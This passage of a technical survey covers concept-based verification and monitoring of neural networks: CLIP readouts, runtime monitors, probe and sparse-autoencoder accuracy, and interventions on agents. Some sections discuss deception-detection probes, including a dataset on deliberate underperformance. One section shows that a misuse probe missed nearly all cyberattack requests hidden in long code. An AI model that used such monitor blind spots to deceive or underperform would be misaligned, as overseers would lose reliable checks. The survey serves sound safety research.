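To validate the readouts, they measured how often test photos of each class satisfied the predicates expected of that class. The rates were high for most predicates but low for those involving the concept "text". *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) examined the same classifier and found that "metallic > tail" also had a low rate on trucks that the classifier had recognised, while "tail > beak", which has nothing to do with trucks, was often true of them.

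A readout could pass this validation perfectly by identifying only the class and reporting strong wheels for every truck, including trucks whose wheels are outside the frame. Comparing the readouts with RIVAL10's annotations of individual photos would reveal this error, but the class-level test also works on datasets without such annotations.

For the verification, they kept only the predicates that held on more than 95% of training photos, and they drew boxes in three ways. In the first, they drew one box per class around the activations of all photos that the classifier assigned to that class. In the second, they included only the photos it assigned correctly. In the third, they split the photos into groups that shared a pattern of neuron activity and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

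Rules held only in small regions. No rule failed in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of those boxes contained a single activation vector, so a proof over one establishes no more than running the classifier on one photo. The other small boxes satisfied some rules and violated others.

Violations were smaller in the box around correctly classified photos than in the box around all photos assigned to the class. Mangal and colleagues expected this because they reasoned that a classifier is more likely to follow the rules when it is right. But the box around correctly classified photos lies inside the other box, so its worst violation could not have been larger, even if correct classification had nothing to do with the concepts.

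They also checked CLIP itself as a classifier, using boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations either side of the mean in each dimension. The solver found counterexamples in every case, and the violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

### When the rule holds but the picture breaks it

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sound only relative to the readouts, which determine what each predicate means. A proof of the example rule establishes an inequality between two cosines, and that result applies to wheels and ears only if the cosines track them.

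An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how a predicate can be true of the classifier's readout but false of the picture. They altered every test photo too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier got all of them wrong. For the altered photos classified as "truck", most of the strength predicates relevant to trucks were true. Suppose one of these photos shows a cat, and "wheels > ears" is true for it. The rule is satisfied, because the classifier outputs "truck" and the readout ranks wheels above ears. But the cat in the picture has ears and no wheels, so if the rule is about pictures, the classifier has broken it.

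This happens because the class and the concept strengths both come from w, so an alteration that moves w towards the activations typical of trucks changes all of them together. The same can happen with ordinary mistakes. The classifier got 163 unaltered test photos wrong, and CLIP got 145 of those right from the image itself. When Hu and colleagues applied CLIP's method of choosing a class to Mw + d instead, it chose the wrong class for 61 of the 145. In one case, the classifier called a plane a ship, and CLIP's method also chose "ship" when applied to the classifier's activations. A concept rule is unlikely to reveal an error of this kind. For the other 84 photos, the method still chose the right class from Mw + d, so the readouts had a better chance of disagreeing with the classifier.

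The theorem that reduces the computation needed for the check therefore also makes the readout depend on the network being examined. A readout that worked from the image would not share the encoder's errors, but the solver would have to handle a second large network. Mangal and colleagues limit their verification to concepts that CLIP represents well, and they expect larger CLIP-like models to improve the readouts. Such models could supply better concept directions, but they could not restore information about ears that the classifier's encoder has discarded.

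*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) argues that because CLIP measures similarity between pictures and words, it can confuse terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon", which matter for recognising a stop sign. The paper also criticises Con_spec for reading concepts from a single layer, since simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers and fade later. It instead uses linear classifiers, which can be attached to any hidden layer but need labelled examples of each concept.

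### Which images a rule covers

Even with a perfect readout, we still have to decide which images a rule should cover. Covering every possible arrangement of pixels is too strong, because most arrangements are noise and engineers learn little from a failure on noise. Checking the rule on a fixed set of test images is just testing. People usually want a rule that covers every realistic image, but Mangal and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem, since nobody knows how to define a set that contains all realistic images and nothing else.

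A box of activations includes combinations that no photo produces and leaves out some realistic photos. It includes the impossible combinations because it lets each activation vary independently, as in the two-activation example. It leaves out realistic photos because its ranges come from a limited sample. RIVAL10 has roughly 2,600 photos per class, so a new photo of the same kind has about a 2 in 2,600 chance of falling outside the observed range on any one activation. Over 512 activations, up to about 40% of new photos could fall outside the box, and the proof would not apply to them. In the terms used for abstract models, the box over-approximates only the photos already collected.

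An image generator can define the scope as well as stand in for a camera. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generators inside the specification to represent realistic changes in the input. This approach also depends on the generator's quality. A failed proof can still be useful because it may show where the generator needs more training data.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) applies the same idea in a benchmark by Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak. A generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all inputs in a small range. The scope is explicit and the concept is a number, so the claim is much less vague than one stated in words. But the second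 network was part of the generator's training, so its estimate could match the requested distance even when the image doesn't show how a vehicle looks at that distance.

Mangal and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by checking rules while the system runs. Each check then covers only the image the camera has just taken, which is certainly realistic, but it provides no information in advance about the next image.

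### Later work on single images

Hu and colleagues tried this suggestion. For each new image, they evaluated all 324 ordered pairs of concepts and compared the pattern of true and false values with stored patterns from correct and incorrect classifications. The monitor flagged the image if its pattern was closer to the incorrect ones. Overall, it caught 16.3% of misclassified photos and passed 95.1% of correctly classified ones. Detection rates for individual classes were between 50% and 100%, but the test included only about four misclassified photos per class. Rates of at least 50% also cannot average to 16.3%, so the overall figure must come from a separate calculation, and it is hard to know which figure to rely on. The monitor was more useful against deliberate alterations, catching 68% of the images from one standard attack and 74% from another while passing 79% and 94% of unaltered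 images, respectively.

*CAFD* (2026) also uses CLIP to find concepts and counts how often each one appears in images that cause a classifier to fail. The counts can direct testers to likely faults, but they aren't meant to prove that none remain.

Dankworth and colleagues look for violations instead of trying to rule them out. One of their rules is that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. Their method searches for a small change to an image that makes the readouts positive for "red" and "octagonal" while the classifier is negative for "stop sign". A violation found this way is an actual input to the network and not just a point in a box, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

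They then retrained classifiers on the violations. In one test, they had pasted a coloured rectangle into each traffic-sign image. Its colour and position depended on the sign's class, so networks could learn to recognise the rectangle instead of the sign. Retraining on rule violations gave slightly better accuracy than retraining on ordinary adversarial images. Across five networks, the gain in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 0 and 0.02. They also warn that a classifier trivially satisfies a rule if the readouts never detect the concepts in the rule's condition. A network that looked only at the rectangle could therefore satisfy the stop-sign rule perfectly.

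Several of Con_spec's creators have since revised the readout in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). CLIP's text vectors and image vectors occupy separate regions of its space, so they subtract the average text vector from the text vectors and the average image vector from the image vectors. Without this correction, a concept whose text vector happens to lie closer to the average image vector has an advantage in every strength comparison, whatever the image shows.

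Their explanations still included some odd concepts, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of crops. One family of networks produced more implausible explanations than the others, and they note that the cause might be a poorer map to CLIP rather than how those networks classify images. An absurd concept in an explanation can therefore indicate a fault in either the classifier or the map to CLIP.

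### What a sequence of decisions adds

An agent's action affects which image comes next, whereas a classifier's answer about an image doesn't. To prove that a camera-driven cart never moves fast near a person, a solver must therefore determine which concepts can be true after each action, as well as which are true now.

This removes much of the benefit of the theorem. The solver can ignore the encoder only because a Con_spec rule concerns a single activation vector. A proof about a run must also cover the next vector, so it needs a model of the camera and either the encoder or a trustworthy bound on the encoder's output. The strength predicate is also a poor fit for many safety claims because it only compares one concept with another. The cart's operator needs to know whether a person is within two metres, and "person > shelf" doesn't establish that.

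Readout errors also matter more over a run. A readout that is right on 99% of images, with independent errors, will be right on every image in a run of 500 less than 1% of the time. Errors on successive camera frames are usually correlated, so more runs will be error-free, but a person the readout misses in one frame may go undetected for many frames.

Monitoring has advanced further here than proof. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a predicate by a set of reference images instead of a caption. The predicate is true when the vector for the current camera image is within a distance ε of the vector for at least one reference image. Rules can then use words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for example to require that a gripper doesn't drop an object until it reaches the box.

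Their method for choosing ε uses recorded runs in which the true answers are known. It makes ε large enough to limit how often the monitor misses the concept in new runs, provided that the new and recorded runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter statistically. In a simple navigation task, this raised the monitor's recall from 83% to 93% but lowered its precision from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor had an average F1 of 0.81 and identified the order of the phases correctly in four of five recordings. In the fifth, the encoder represented different phases similarly, and the monitor failed.

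Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret these predicates. A reference image of a gripper holding a block also shows the table, the lighting and the block's colour, and the distance ε may depend on any of them. The limit on missed cases also no longer applies if a change in policy takes the robot to places unlike those in the recordings.

Other researchers work on proofs for the complete loop of camera, network and vehicle. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the task into scenarios, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) seeks probabilistic guarantees. A Con_spec rule could contribute to such a proof by limiting what the perception network can output in a given situation. The rule would first have to hold over a region that contains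 the images the vehicle will encounter, but in the case study the only regions without violations contained one image each.

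## Whether a feature means what its label says

A proof about the "near" readout applies to people near the cart only if the readout and the concept agree (premise 2). Label accuracy is the extent to which they agree over the whole scope. A disagreement is either a missed case, where the concept is present but the readout is false, or a false alarm, where the concept is absent but the readout is true.

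If a claim says that something never happens, the dangerous error is the one that makes an unsafe state look safe. For the cart, that error is a missed person. For some claims, it is a false alarm. For example, if an agent must never delete a file without the owner's permission, a readout that shows permission nobody gave will make an unauthorized deletion look safe. But most hazards involve the presence of something, so missed cases usually matter most.

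A label can be much less accurate than it appears on the data used to find the feature. Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder's feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, because the feature is inactive on the texts it misses. Researchers usually test a probe on labelled examples held back from training. Those examples come from the same collection as the training data, so a good result is weak evidence that the label is accurate for other kinds of input that the scope may include.

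### Probes that learn a stand-in

A probe is trained to find a direction in the activations that separates the two groups of examples. If the groups also differ in something other than the concept, the probe can learn that difference instead. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and found that the two sets differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets. The researchers removed these differences before running their experiments.

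A probe trained to detect a property of words can also memorise which words have it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this called the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first probe's score is weak evidence that it found the concept.

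In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied probes that detect deception in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes often failed on deception datasets outside their training data, apparently because they relied on surface features of the training texts. Yoo and Skapars split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A language model then read the texts at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. Probes restricted to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap to an oracle on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. The activations therefore contained a more general signal than the one the original probes had used.

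Less sensitive concepts have the same problem. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes estimating how well people write in a foreign language lost 37.9% of their performance on text collections they weren't trained on.

### Features with holes

A sparse autoencoder's feature can miss part of its concept even if training goes as intended. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this problem "feature absorption". It happens when one concept includes another, as "starts with S" includes the word "short".

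Training penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose five inputs contain a broad concept, one of them also contains a narrower concept, and each concept has strength 1. With a separate feature for each concept, the total strength is 5 + 1 = 6. The autoencoder can instead learn a merged feature that points along both directions and use it alone on the fifth input. If the two directions are perpendicular, this feature needs a strength of √2, so the total falls to 4 + 1.41 = 5.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the merged one. The broad feature is then inactive on one of the five inputs that contain its concept, although it is never active on an input that lacks it.

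Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in the same proportions. They then found it in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model for which Google has published sparse autoencoders. One feature detected words starting with S quite well, with an F1 of 0.81, but stayed inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as the first feature's direction was, but the feature activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly as much first-letter information.

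They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. There was more of it in autoencoders with more features or with fewer features active at once. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

Absorption is especially troublesome for safety claims because the missed cases can share a pattern. A feature for "making a threat" could work on most threats but miss every case of blackmail, if blackmail is common enough to have its own feature. Nobody knows how often this happens with threats. Absorption is easier to test with first letters, because people agree on which words start with S but not always on what counts as a threat.

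Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed cases without defining the concept. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 texts that activate it, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Among 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 in an automatic test, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so most of the failures were genuine missed cases.

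About 94% of the well-labelled features therefore responded to more than half of the new texts, which is encouraging but far from a guarantee. Even a feature that responds to all ten texts could have a miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The new texts also imitate ones that already activate the feature, so the test may leave out a whole category, such as blackmail. Tian and colleagues also excluded 79% of the features they had sampled from this autoencoder because the features were too rare or no longer responded to shortened examples.

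### Features that split or fail to return

As an autoencoder gets more features, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together, the two features detected words starting with the letter much better than either did alone.

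Splitting is less serious than absorption because people can combine the fragments with "or", so that the readout for "starts with L" is true if any of them is active. However, they have to find every fragment. If they miss one, the readout can be false for words that do start with L, as happens with absorption.

Features can also change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired features across two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between its directions was at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose autoencoder was also larger.

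Some of the features that did not reappear in the other run were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other run had an unrelated label and a much lower score. So one run can miss a concept that another run finds, and a safety team that needs the concept might never learn that it was available.

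In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost always returned accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while those that almost never returned had little individual effect and often responded to fragments of words. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs seem to divide up the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built an autoencoder from the most stable ones. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

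Instability is more worrying for rare concepts, which include many hazards, than for common ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Even the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are reproducible.

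Because of this instability, a label applies only to the autoencoder it came from. If engineers retrain the autoencoder, they have to find the concept again and repeat every test of its accuracy. Instability doesn't make a particular proof wrong, because a proof uses one readout with a fixed formula.

### Readouts on new kinds of input

Smith and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs, because a readout built from a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can use every direction in the activations. They tested this on Gemma 2 9B with the task of detecting harmful intent. The test set had 3,850 prompts from new sources, some wrapped in new instructions. Some of these instructions made an alarming text harmless, for example by asking the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

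The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this is a poor test of sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder divided the activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise any better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had not found the right concept. This disagreement matters little for premise 2. Harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, or the autoencoder may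 have learned it badly, but in either case the vocabulary lacks an accurate feature for it.

The interpretability company Goodfire argues that such comparisons may underestimate sparse autoencoders because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. That is a fair criticism of many comparisons, but Smith and colleagues used unfamiliar test data, and the ordinary probe still performed better.

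Ordinary probes can also fail badly when the input changes. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and 99.13% of long ones, which hid the request in a lot of code. This probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 1,000-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only about 0.1% of that average. The probe may still have given high scores to the tokens containing the request.

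A probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest result largely solved this problem. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.03% of the long attacks. Training another probe directly on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.34% but took 22 times the resources. A third design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Readouts also become less reliable when people try to evade them.

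### How labels get their scores

An autoencoder can have a million features, so researchers use language models to label them and score the labels. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to describe the feature in at most 30 words. A second model used the description to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. Its predictions matched those of human judges 97.3% of the time in a test with 30 features.

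There are several versions of this procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three:

- In detection, the judge sorts whole texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.
- In fuzzing, the judge decides whether particular tokens activate it.
- In simulation, the judge predicts how strong the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.

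A label can score well even when its feature misses many cases of the concept, because of how researchers choose the test texts. The detection test in that paper uses the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and ten random ones. Suppose a concept appears in one text out of a hundred and the feature catches only half of those cases. A random text then has a 0.5% chance of being a missed case, so about 95% of tests include no missed cases. In those tests, the judge can get every answer right and give the label a perfect score, even though the feature misses half of the texts where the concept appears.

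*C²R* shows this with real features. Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with different methods, using five random starts for each method. The absorption rate below is roughly how often a first-letter feature fails because a narrower feature has taken over.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Average label score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.930 |
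| C²R | 0.066 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.931 |

Absorption varies fivefold across the autoencoders, but their label scores are almost identical, so choosing by label score would not help anyone avoid the autoencoder with the most absorption.

The absorption test avoids this problem by using an ordinary probe to find words that the feature should have caught. Chanin and colleagues then switched features off to see which one represented the concept in its place. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that a later version instead measures how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction, which works more consistently across layers. Both versions need a good probe for the concept, so they are hard to apply to a feature that nobody expected to find.

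Smith and colleagues point out that averaging scores over randomly chosen features gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is active all the time, so an autoencoder can score well even if its most active features are hard to interpret. They suggest weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

The test materials can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Most texts that activated a feature were cropped so that its strongest token was in the middle. The rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, which doesn't use the label, had an accuracy of 0.979, while the language models given the label averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the website doesn't store them. When the marks were placed at random on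 the texts that didn't activate the feature, the rule's accuracy was still 0.880.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen tested a different scorer on ordinary passages without this clue. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain real information, but probably less than the stored scores suggest.

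Researchers can also drop the label and test whether the texts that activate a feature belong together, for instance by asking a judge to spot one that doesn't fit. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), language models' scores on such a task correlated with human scores at 0.84. Testing without labels avoids errors in their wording, but it still starts from texts that activate the feature, so it can't reveal texts that should activate the feature but don't.

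### Making readouts more accurate

If people already know which concept they need and have labelled examples, the evidence favours an ordinary probe. A probe beat sparse features at detecting harmful intent, and Chanin and colleagues found no autoencoder whose features matched a probe at recognising first letters. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. They can also help clean the examples for a probe. Smith and colleagues, for instance, used them to discover the formatting differences in their own data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such problems about as well.

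Combining readouts can reduce missed cases. If the "near" readout is true whenever any of several probes detects a person, adding a probe never increases the number of people it misses. A solver can handle this combination easily, because it only has to check several inequalities instead of one. Two probes that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. Probes trained on the same examples probably share many of their errors, so the real gain is likely smaller. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no way to consistently improve a group of ordinary classifiers by adding sparse-feature probes.

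Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone. This works well for an alarm, but it would be of little use in a proof because the solver would have to represent Gemini as well as the probe.

Adjusting the threshold also trades missed detections against false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues set theirs, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because a monitor that constantly interrupts harmless users is impractical. In a proof that a hazard never occurs, misses matter more than false alarms, so someone who reuses a monitor's probe there should lower its threshold. How far to lower it depends on how much error is acceptable in the claim.

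Newer training methods make absorption less common. Matryoshka autoencoders, which had the lowest rate in the table, are trained so that small groups of features can rebuild the activations on their own. This makes a broad feature less likely to stay inactive when a narrower one is active. The tradeoff is that these autoencoders rebuild activations slightly less accurately.

C²R changes the penalty instead. For each pair of features with similar directions, it squares each feature's strengths across a batch of inputs, adds up the squares and takes the square root, then adds the two features' results. In the earlier example with five inputs, separate features give √5 + √1 = 3.24, while the merged solution gives √4 + √2 = 3.41. The new penalty is therefore lower for separate features, whereas the ordinary penalty was lower for the merged solution. Jin and colleagues proved that their penalty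 discourages absorption under a condition that held in 88.1% of the absorption cases they checked.

More training data is not a substitute for these changes. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens.

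## Whether the agent acts on the concept

A readout can be perfectly accurate even if the concept has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the warehouse cart's network computes two activations, p for "a person is ahead" and v for "a safety vest is ahead". Each is 1 if the thing is present and 0 otherwise. The score for braking is 2v, and the score for driving on is always 1. If everyone in the warehouse wears a vest, p and v are always equal, and a probe that reads p detects people without error. The explanation "the cart brakes because it detects a person" fits every recorded run. But when a visitor without a vest is ahead, p = 1 and v = 0, so braking scores 0 and the cart drives on.

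Premise 3 rules this out by requiring that the agent's choices depend on the concepts in the way the explanation states. Recordings can't show whether they do if people and vests always appear together, so researchers have to separate the two concepts inside the network.

### Changing a concept inside the network

In an intervention, researchers run the network on an input and pause at a chosen layer. They change only the part of the activations that represents the concept, then run the remaining layers. If the explanation is correct, the action should change as predicted. When the cart sees a worker in a vest, setting p to 0 has no effect, because braking still scores 2. Setting v to 0 and leaving p at 1 makes the cart drive on, so the cart acts on the vest.

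Real networks rarely have one activation per concept, so researchers usually add a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations. This can also disturb other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Adding a large enough vector in any direction might change the action, so careful experiments also add random vectors of the same length for comparison.

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) gives working definitions of sufficient, necessary and specific features. Applied to the cart, these definitions make a feature sufficient if activating it makes the cart brake, necessary if suppressing it stops the cart from braking, and specific if random features don't have the same effect. "Sufficient" and "necessary" are weaker here than in logic, because they describe one trained model under the interventions and inputs tested. A feature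 the network uses can also fail the necessity test if another part of the network computes the same information.

### An agent that plans its moves

Early research on game-playing agents mostly examined which concepts the agents represent. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues also tested whether an agent acts on the concepts it represents.

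Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no explicit model of the game, but its network has three layers that each keep 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes on these numbers to predict the direction from which the agent will next enter each square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. Each probe has only 160 parameters, which leaves little room for memorisation. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, so the agent had probably worked out its future moves internally.

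The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

To test whether the agent follows this plan, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the average success rates for five trained probes and for five random ones with vectors of similar length.

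| Layer changed | Agent's own route: trained | Agent's own route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked much better than the random ones, which is strong evidence that the represented plan influences the agent's moves. In layer 3, the random vectors' success rates for the agent's own route had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. This is possible only if at least one of the five random vectors redirected the agent in more than half of the levels. An experiment with a single random vector could therefore have been very misleading.

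The success rates still don't give a rule that a proof could use. An intervention may have failed because the added vector didn't change the plan or because the agent didn't follow the changed plan, and only the second would count against premise 3. The 200 levels of each type are also made from 25 hand-made designs, each in eight orientations, and cover a small part of the positions the agent can reach.

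### Neurons that match a logical formula

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) looked for concepts in individual neurons of agents that play Blackjack and land a simulated spacecraft. It adapted a method from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which described neurons in image and language networks by logical combinations of simple concepts.

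A simple concept is a condition on the state, such as "the player's cards total 18". The method treats a neuron as true when its activation is positive, then searches for the combination of up to five conditions that best matches it over 10,000 states. It measures the match by Jaccard similarity, the number of states where the neuron and the combination are both true divided by the number where at least one is. One Blackjack neuron had a similarity of 0.92 with "the total is between 17 and 21". Its connections add more to the score for sticking (taking no more cards) than to the score for hitting (taking another).

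To test this interpretation, Jiang and colleagues changed the player's total from 20 to 14 while the dealer showed a 9. The neuron's activation fell from 2.044 to −1.030, and the agent switched from sticking to hitting. They take results like this as evidence that the concepts reflect the network's decision-making. But they changed the cards rather than setting the neuron's activation directly, so every other neuron that responds to the total could have changed as well. Any competent Blackjack player would make the same switch, so it does not show that this neuron caused the agent's decision.

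An intervention on the neuron would keep the total at 20 and set the activation from 2.044 to zero. The neuron's connection weights are 0.371 for sticking and 0.157 for hitting, so this would reduce sticking's lead over hitting by (0.371 − 0.157) × 2.044, or about 0.44. The action would change only if sticking had been ahead by less than that. The same calculation for a neuron that responds to a strong dealer's card gives a contribution of about 0.12. A neuron can match a concept closely and favour the expected action but have too little influence to decide it.

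### Language-model agents

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gives researchers another place to intervene. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines an agent that moves through a grid world. The researchers cut its reasoning short, inserted text in favour of the second most likely action, and made the model choose. If the model had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 0.7 when its reasoning was cut, it switched to the action the text favoured every time. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or more. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the text mattered.

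The written reasoning therefore affects the action, although the effect weakens as the model becomes more certain. This doesn't show that a concept read from the activations has the same effect. For interventions on activations, the study reports how often the action changed at all and how often it changed to the intended action. Only a change to the intended action supports a specific explanation, since damaging the network can also change what it does.

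*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds a direction in a model's activations that controls whether the agent calls a tool, such as a search engine. The same direction works across different tools, subjects and forms of request. The paper also finds that the surrounding instructions incline the agent to call a tool, and that the content of some requests suppresses this inclination. This differs from the most natural explanation, which is that the agent calls a tool when it recognises a need for one.

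The two explanations can make the same predictions for every familiar request but different ones for an unusual request. If the agent doesn't recognise a request as either needing a tool or not needing one, the first explanation predicts no tool call, while the second predicts one. A safety claim about what the agent does without permission could depend on which explanation is correct.

Engineers can also change the situation itself. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the action should change when the decisive fact changes and stay the same when irrelevant details change. The scoring program fixes the expected action in advance and keeps it out of the prompt. Engineers would test the cart with people who aren't wearing vests and with vests that no one is wearing. The paper makes no claim about the model's internal mechanism. Passing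 is evidence about behaviour in the tested situations, while a single action is enough to disprove an explanation that predicted a different one.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Most explanations involve several concepts that affect one another, and causal abstraction can test the whole explanation at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on how networks work internally, partly to avoid plausible explanations that don't reflect how a model works. The explanation is an algorithm with named variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if a map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the activations.

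*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with a four-item task. The answer is "true" if the first two items are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. One possible algorithm computes a variable A for whether the first pair is equal and a variable B for whether the second pair is equal, then checks whether A and B agree.

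When an input's first pair is equal and its second is not, A is true and B is false, so the algorithm answers "false". Suppose a second input has an unequal first pair, so its A is false. If we copy this A into the run on the first input, A and B agree and the answer becomes "true". Researchers make the same exchange in the network. A map φ turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates φ(h), some of which are set aside for A. The researchers replace those coordinates with their values from the second input, apply φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

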